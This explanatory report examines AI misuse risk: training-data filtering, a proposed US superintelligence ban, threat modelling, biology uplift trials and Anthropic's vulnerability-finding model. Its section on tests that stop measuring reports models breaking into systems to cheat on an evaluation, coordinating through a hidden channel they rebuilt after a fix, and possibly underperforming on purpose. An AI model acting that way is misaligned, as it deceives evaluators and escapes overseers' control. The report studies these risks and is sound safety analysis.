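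Supporters reply that some defences work without anyone knowing the disease in advance. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. A single case would then lead to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new cases in the tenth round of infection. If protective equipment and early isolation cut transmission by 70%, each person would infect only 0.9 others and the outbreak would die out. With a 60% cut, each person would infect 1.2 others and the outbreak would continue, but the tenth round would bring only about six new cases, giving researchers much more time to produce a vaccine. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses at once.

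Someone has to pay for these measures before an attack, and they would reduce deaths without preventing the attack. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or a defence too hard to build, to avoid a catastrophe. She also thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The objection is therefore strong in biology, where DNA screening and tight limits on a narrow set of model abilities are needed while the slower defences are built. It is weaker for software, where defenders can repair most flaws if they have the time and staff.

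Toner limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would be enough to deal with machines more capable than their makers. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous new tools, but they have never lived with such machines.

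## The view that some capabilities should not be built

Some researchers and legislators think frontier safety frameworks, licences and adaptation come too late, because they all deal with a dangerous ability that some model already has. A thief can copy a model's weights, and another company can rediscover the method behind them, so anyone trying to contain an ability has to succeed year after year. Suppose five developers each hold a model with such an ability, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing control of it. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five keep control is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, after one year and about 35% after two. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

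A developer that never builds a dangerous capability cannot lose control of it, but this protects the public only if nobody else builds it either. People who hold this view therefore propose different kinds of restraint. A developer can decide on its own to leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data. A legislature can ban specific capabilities for everyone under its jurisdiction. Governments can also slow or pause the development of all advanced models, which would hold back even dangerous capabilities that nobody has identified.

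### Filtering the training data

A language model's knowledge of pathogens comes mostly from documents in its training data. To filter these, a developer first runs a check that takes little compute, such as a search for specialist terms, over the whole collection, then uses a classifier to choose which flagged documents to discard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, lists filtering and post-training as the two current safeguards that change the model itself. Post-training refers to the later rounds of training, which include teaching a model to refuse.

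Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training, because the weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. If developers filter that material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so an attacker has to find the missing documents and train the model on them, which takes more work and skill.

*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data limits what a model learns about biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using all the text for some models and a filtered version for others. The filter combined a list of terms with a classifier and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less of the biology that the researchers used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and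 the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant after up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. In earlier work, safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering outperformed the post-training safeguards that the team tested by more than a factor of ten.

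Those 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so the cost of computing would deter few attackers. Collecting that much specialised material and knowing how to train on it is harder. That would probably stop a novice working alone, but it would not stop a well-funded state laboratory, which also needs less help from a model.

A more serious weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt. A model with a search tool can likewise look up published papers, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find or scattered across many sources.

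The models in the experiment were also small. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it did learn, as NIST warned. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, includes the stronger argument that a system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will inevitably understand explosives. That is probably true of general principles, but it is less convincing for practical details that even good chemists have to look up or learn in a laboratory.

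A developer also has to decide what to filter before it trains the model, and correcting a mistake may require more training. It can't give a vetted virologist an exemption, as Anthropic can through Mythos. It could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but that would bring back the risk of someone stealing dangerous weights.

### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI took a similar approach to cyberattacks, removing material about them from the training data of its new model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

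The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the increase.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. It is therefore not a clean test of filtering from the start, because the base kept whatever it had already learned about attacks. Filtering the original data might have achieved more. Still, Kimi K3 scored 33% on that same base, so most of the later model's skill must have come from the new training, and most of it came without the attack material.

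Maier describes that new training as much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hundreds of kinds of task and is rewarded when it succeeds. This suggests why filtering does less against hacking than against weapons knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same careful reading as repairing one, so no filter can remove the texts that teach one skill without removing those that teach the other. A model can also practise on a computer, which shows at once whether its code works. It cannot learn that way how a pathogen behaves in a laboratory, so for weapons knowledge it depends much more on documents, which a developer can remove.

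Moonshot's cut was still worth making, because it made more work for attackers with little apparent harm to the model's other uses. But a model that scores 81% remains a very capable tool for attackers, who can fine-tune it on public security material. Developers who want much lower scores would probably have to make the model worse at programming, and few customers would buy such a model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

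A law could impose that loss on every developer at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a parallel effort in the United Kingdom.

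For misuse, a second prohibition in the bill matters more. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the list of six traits, which includes the capacity to:

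- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- give uplift in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The hacking and weapons traits are dual-use capabilities that frontier safety frameworks also cover. A framework lets a developer keep a model with such an ability if its safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, even having the model on a company's own servers would be illegal, regardless of safeguards. The bill would therefore give developers a strong reason to filter their training data, since a model that never gained the ability would be lawful.

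A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these rules. According to the sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how difficult removing such capabilities could be. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

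The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on whoever funds and appoints the department's staff, and a government could extend it for years by leaving posts unfilled. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and approval before each public deployment.

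Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### A narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He calls the bill a priority for the new Congress and thinks it might win some Republican votes. The day before Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also urges Congress to act decisively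 on automated AI research.

Such a ban would affect misuse by giving defenders more time, not by forbidding models to find software flaws or advise on pathogens. If AI progress doubles in speed, an ability that hospitals expected in a year arrives in six months, but replacing their old systems takes as long as before. The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth and Microsoft's call for legal limits on development could have a similar effect.

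Recursive self-improvement is hard to define. *Reason* points out that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments, so a narrow ban would have to specify how much of the work people must still do. A rule against research with no human direction would be clear enough to enforce, but it would not cover most of the ways models speed up research today. A stricter rule would also cover ordinary programming tools.

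### Models that already have the traits

*Reason*'s main objection is that the September bill would outlaw AI that people use now. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. A single trait is enough for a model to be banned, so the models they described would be illegal to possess. The weapons trait might also cover some of them, since Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for known weapons. *Reason* adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

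Some supporters would accept this result. They see no reason to exempt an existing model that is already dangerous just because a company built it quickly. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But a hospital using a frontier model capable of hacking would lose access to it, even if the hospital used the model for something else.

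Congress could narrow the ban to abilities that reach a specified level, such as helping a novice complete an entire weapons project. Regulators would then need tests that show when a model has reached that level, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its own biology thresholds suggests the results would often be unclear. A vague boundary is much worse in a law that carries a prison sentence than in a company's policy, because developers would stay well below it and give up harmless abilities too.

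### What defenders would lose

A prohibition takes the tool from defenders as well as attackers. For this reason, the National Research Council committee preferred reviewing worrying biology experiments to banning them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were able to warn governments about weak cryptography because they had built models that could find the weaknesses. If they had not built them, the cryptography would have been just as weak, and a foreign intelligence service might have discovered this first.

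Advocates of a ban can answer that defenders need these models mainly because attackers will have them. If nobody built a model that finds thousands of flaws in a week, defenders would not need one to repair flaws that quickly. This argument depends on nearly everyone obeying the ban. A ban would also prevent defenders from using AI to repair old flaws that skilled people already exploit without it.

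Defenders would lose less from a prohibition in biology than in hacking. A vaccine researcher needs to know a great deal of virology but seldom needs advice on making a pathogen more dangerous or dispersing it. Some defensive work does use such knowledge, such as the proposed training of DNA-screening models on malicious designs, but a few secure laboratories could keep specialised models for it. The case for prohibition is therefore strongest for a narrow set of weapons abilities, where filtering is also most effective. It is much weaker for hacking, because defenders need the ability every day and filtering does little.

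### Rivals abroad

An American law does not bind Chinese developers, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. At the United Nations in September, President Trump described superintelligence as a race the United States must win. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is far more sympathetic to regulation than Trump. He sees arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

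The hospitals in the earlier example needed 18 months to prepare but had only 12 before open models gained a hacking ability. If every developer paused for six months before building the ability, the hospitals would have their 18 months. If only the closed American developers paused and foreign open developers carried on at the same speed, open models would still gain the ability in 12 months. The hospitals would get no extra time, and could lose much of the period in which trusted defenders might have used the closed models to find flaws first.

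This assumes that foreign developers do not depend on American ones. *The Decoder* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is right and the practice is common, a pause at the American frontier would also slow the open models behind it. It is hard to say by how much, because these companies also do their own research.

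The sponsors respond by seeking agreements abroad. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban, and the first summary adds coordination with allies and export controls. Some developers might welcome such agreements. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a 2023 call by more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists for a pause of at least six months. It also cites more recent statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were open to pausing or slowing down if other countries did the same.

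An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train frontier models, so a limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a ban on a particular skill. To check for a skill, they would have to test the model, and a government that had secretly built a hacking model would be unlikely to hand it over.

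## Can dangerous capabilities be recognised before release?

Inspectors enforcing an international ban, a licensing agency, and a developer following its own framework would all need to find out what a model can do before other people get hold of it. None of them can test for everything, so they first have to decide which harms worry them and what someone would need to cause each one, and then choose tests to match.

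### From a harm to a list of steps

A threat model begins with one harmful outcome and one kind of attacker. The analyst lists the steps the attacker must take to cause that outcome, identifies what currently stops them at each step, and asks whether the AI model would remove that obstacle. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this method to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. It divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The paper describes these judgements as subjective and uses phrases such as "realistic possibility" to avoid making them seem objective.

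An attack fails if any one step fails, so counting the steps that a model makes easier can mislead. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing the first of four steps, 80% for the second, 50% for the third and 2% for the fourth. The chance of completing all four is 0.72%. A model that made the first three steps certain would raise this to 2%, while a model that only improved the fourth step, to 10%, would raise it to 3.6%. Analysts therefore look for the bottleneck, which differs between attackers.

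CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures each attacker as climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for them. The rungs are money, skill, staff, materials and access. An attacker may already have some of these, AI can add some of the missing ones, and the gap that remains is the attacker's distance to harm. A model might explain uranium enrichment to someone in a basement, but that person would still have no centrifuges or fissile material. The same explanation could save significant time for a state that already has nuclear engineers and a civilian reactor programme.

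On this account, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it noticeably lowers an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. CSIS wants evaluators to record the outcome and attacker they have in mind, what the attacker already has, and which bottleneck the model weakens. It also wants them to record how much faster, larger, more reliable, easier to hide or less dependent on expertise the attack becomes, which obstacles remain, and whether defenders gain from the same ability. Most benchmarks record only whether the model completed a task.

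### Choosing which attackers to plan for

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, starts from the premise that an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. Co-author Stephen Casper explained the main ideas in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). The team defines "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from existing frontier AI laws. Casper expects the attacker to use either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

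If Casper is right, testing the public version of a chatbot with strong safeguards misses most of the danger. Evaluators also need to test models with the safeguards switched off, and to test open-weight models, including the American ones that the US government's voluntary programme exempts.

Other researchers doubt that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons deserve so much attention. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and that many of the anticipated AI threats are still hypothetical. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and everyday operations. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional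 attacks as seriously as weapons of mass destruction and to hire terrorism specialists. Hiring them would cost little and would probably improve the threat models. It is harder to justify putting equal effort into testing for conventional attacks, because a model's help with one usually adds fewer possible deaths than its help with a contagious disease would.

Any list of threats will be incomplete, and nobody will test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the central weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts can estimate their probabilities.

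### Question benchmarks

The easiest evidence to collect comes from asking the model questions and marking its answers automatically. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test suite that takes multiple-choice questions on computer attacks from several existing collections. The suite shuffles the answer options because an option's position in the list may affect whether a model picks it. Its chemical and biological tests progress from recognising a hazard (memory) to diagnosing a dangerous phenomenon (comprehension) and then designing a procedure (application).

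A high score on biology and chemistry questions shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could extract it, notice a wrong answer or use the knowledge in a laboratory. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. By 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that frontier models beat expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests, but models from that year gave novices little measurable help with practical work.

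A low score is more reassuring, since a model that gets elementary virology wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through an advanced project. But that reassurance ends once someone connects the model to a search engine or a specialised database.

### Automated tasks and the effort testers make

In a task test, the model has to do something and a program checks whether it succeeded. Cyber tests often hide a short piece of text called a flag inside a vulnerable system, and a model that produces the flag has almost certainly broken in. A good result therefore shows that the model has the skill being tested, at least against a target with no staff watching for intruders.

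A poor test result is ambiguous because the tester may have given the model too little time, the wrong tools or a bad prompt. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it depends partly on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, a tester has about a 1% chance of seeing the ability in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a thousand.

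Attackers can afford a thousand attempts when each costs a few dollars and a computer can check whether it worked. This is much easier in software than in biology, where one attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials. A cyber evaluation should therefore state its budget, because testers who spend far less than a plausible attacker would cannot rule out much capability.

### Experts and volunteers

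Automatic marking fails when grading an answer requires judgement, such as deciding whether a research plan would work. In these cases, companies ask specialists to spend hours or days working with the model and grade the results. Anthropic relied heavily on such exercises when it decided that Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 fell short of its threshold for new biological weapons.

Experts who test a model find subtle errors that a multiple-choice test would miss, and they can follow up promising answers. But a strong result may depend as much on the expert as on the model, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do with the model. A weak result may only mean that the few experts involved did not find the right prompts in the time they had. Another group might reach a different conclusion, and secrecy about dangerous material makes it hard for outsiders to check either group's work.

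A controlled trial accounts for the expert's contribution by comparing two groups of volunteers. Researchers randomly give one group the model and the other only the internet, then measure the difference in their results, which is uplift in the strict sense. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with the internet-only group. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

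*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that studies of AI and biological attack have often disagreed because they measured different things. A 2024 RAND trial found no statistically significant improvement in attack planning, while a RAND paper from December 2025 concluded that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. Finding out whether written help, even a feasible protocol, gives novices practical ability requires testing them in a laboratory.

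### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in what they describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, each volunteer could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory.

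The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks were not linked into a single project. Three were the core steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The researchers gave the volunteers goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The volunteers also had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

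The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. All the volunteers had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of the core sequence, before the volunteers started work.

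| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. The main outcome's P value was far above that. The cell-culture result became significant only after the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions, and excluding people weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other explanations. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

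Other measures favoured AI more consistently. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

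So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Doubling the odds of completing the core sequence would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. With the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

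These models may therefore have helped novices even though the trial found "no significant difference". The trial shows that they did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, and the combined estimate makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps, but they could study at home and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

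The results transfer poorly to the models of late 2026. The volunteers had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the study, and developers have released several generations since. Anthropic already treats one of these newer models, Opus 5.5, as having reached its threshold for known weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The volunteers' difficulties indicate what newer models might change. In the DNA-assembly task, models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes. Manual skill may be harder to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users, so more practice with chatbots alone might not have helped. Only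 another trial could show the extent to which better models overcome these problems. The results of this one appeared six months after its last session, which is too long for a company to wait each time if it releases a new model every few months.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

The answer is much clearer for software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it offered only to selected defenders. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that in about a month of testing the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

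Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two software flaws that maintainers have since repaired. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. An attacker could have crashed a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

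The Anthropic team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the report was real and interesting.

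The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A tester with a $500 budget would probably have missed it.

Searching for unknown flaws also avoids a common weakness of benchmarks, which is that a model may reproduce a known flaw because its training data described it. Human specialists checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Outsiders had to take much of the rest on trust at the time of the announcement, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details of the others. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that readers could later confirm that it had not altered them.

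Finding a flaw is only one step towards an attack. The FFmpeg flaw would have been hard to exploit, and the model failed to produce a working attack from another flaw, in software that separates customers' machines in the cloud. To measure the next step, the researchers asked the model to write code that exploited flaws an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

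Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote, not a trial, but it bears on whether someone without the skill can get the result, which Hong and colleagues were trying to measure. In software the model can do the practical work itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less than it does in a laboratory.

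Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

### When tests stop measuring

Mythos Preview was also too capable for the tests that Anthropic had been using. It solved all 35 challenges in the Cybench benchmark on every trial, and Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" in its system card, as quoted by the newsletter kenhuangus. When every strong model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated and cannot show which model is better or by how much. On a harder test, in which models must reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

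Saturation also misled outside observers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that early comparisons put Mythos Preview close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the top of the scale. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version that defenders received in April was much stronger. A regulator could make the same mistake if a developer submitted one version for testing and released a later one.

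Models may also behave differently because they are in a test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they obtained information that helped them cheat on the cyber evaluation they were taking. Any score from that evaluation would have been worthless as a measure of how well they could do the intended tasks, although the break-in revealed more ability than a high score would have. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had already been coordinating some weeks earlier to cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models recreated their communication channel within days.

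Anthropic cited recent incidents in cyber evaluations when it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Testers now also have to contain the model, because a test realistic enough to reveal a dangerous ability may let the model use it.

A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose. Testers can make this harder by disguising tests as ordinary work, or by fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out what it can do. They still cannot be certain that a low score reflects the model's real ability. High scores are easier to trust when the result is something a model can't fake, such as a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

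### Combinations and sudden jumps

Evaluators cannot try every set of tools that users may later connect to a model. Ten possible tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Some combinations matter a great deal. CSIS reports that, in research published in 2026, scientists used specialised AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. They also needed expert knowledge, further software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and a laboratory. Evaluating a chatbot on its own would not show how much of that expert work it could take over once connected to the same tools.

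It is harder to say whether tests can give warning of a sudden jump. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in its tests the model's success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero. A month later, it announced Mythos Preview. Anyone who had used the earlier score to predict the new model's ability would have badly underestimated it. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's doubt that Anthropic's biology tests would reveal a step change in advance.

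Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose an exploit requires a model to get ten steps right. If the model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed exploits. Testers who record only completed exploits will see almost no progress until late, but they could see it earlier by scoring each step.

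*A Behavioural Framework* includes a test of this sort, which estimates a model's ability to copy itself by combining its success rates on smaller tasks. Hong and colleagues also learned more from their 22 intermediate steps than from the nine people who finished the core sequence. Measuring steps does not help if a model reaches the same result by a different route, and someone still has to judge whether the right steps are listed. But measuring steps seems to be the best early warning available, and it requires little more than the tests developers already run.

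### What experts have not agreed on

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. Its 29 authors, who come from universities, think tanks and standards groups, sort the problems into three kinds: questions on which there is no scientific or technical consensus, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and practices that experts agree on but organisations carry out badly. They propose no solutions, and they warn that a stage with few listed problems may be one that researchers have barely studied.

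The distinction is useful because each kind of problem calls for different work. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful uplift, and more research and debate could narrow that disagreement. Testing with too small a budget is a failure of practice, and a regulator could correct it by setting a minimum standard.

Older risk management methods are difficult to apply to general-purpose models. Under safety standards, an organisation begins by stating what its product is for and who will use it, and most AI standards are written for systems with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use and user, so the later steps rely on an incomplete description. Threat models partly fill this gap because they start from possible harms instead of intended uses.

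Even a perfect capability test would leave much of the risk unmeasured. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from national security that calculates risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Threat includes both what attackers can do and what they want, so testing a model helps measure only part of one factor. A model with a given hacking score is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run old software than to one whose hospitals have replaced it.

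To estimate how much harm an AI capability could cause, analysts need evidence of how attackers' abilities have led to damage in the past. In cyber security, that evidence is scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and intelligence products that describe attacks in incompatible ways. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a single database of past operations that records the attackers' abilities and aims, the defences they met and the outcome. Researchers could then build models that link a measured skill to its likely consequences. There have been few biological attacks to record, so analysts in that field have to rely more on expert opinion.

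The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, most of them with doctorates, how likely a human-caused epidemic would be in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models achieved certain test results by early 2026. The institute also found that the experts underestimated what models could already do. Experts who gave the lower figure because they thought an ability was years away should therefore have given a higher one if a model already had it.

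## Where should the thresholds lie?

A test shows what a model can do, but someone still has to choose the result at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Laws and company policies define this threshold by the computation used to train the model, the abilities it shows in tests, or the harm people expect from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three and gives each a different role.

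| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Number of training operations | What the model can do in tests | Probability and severity of harm |
| When a developer can know the figure | Before training | During and after training | After also estimating who would misuse the model and how well defences would hold |
| How it fails | Better methods give the same ability for fewer operations | Vague wording, or tests that miss an ability | Estimates that nobody can check |
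| Job proposed by Koessler and colleagues | Filter that picks out models to examine | Trigger for safeguards | Guide for setting capability thresholds |

### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

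For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. A model with the same number of parameters would reach 10^26 only if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

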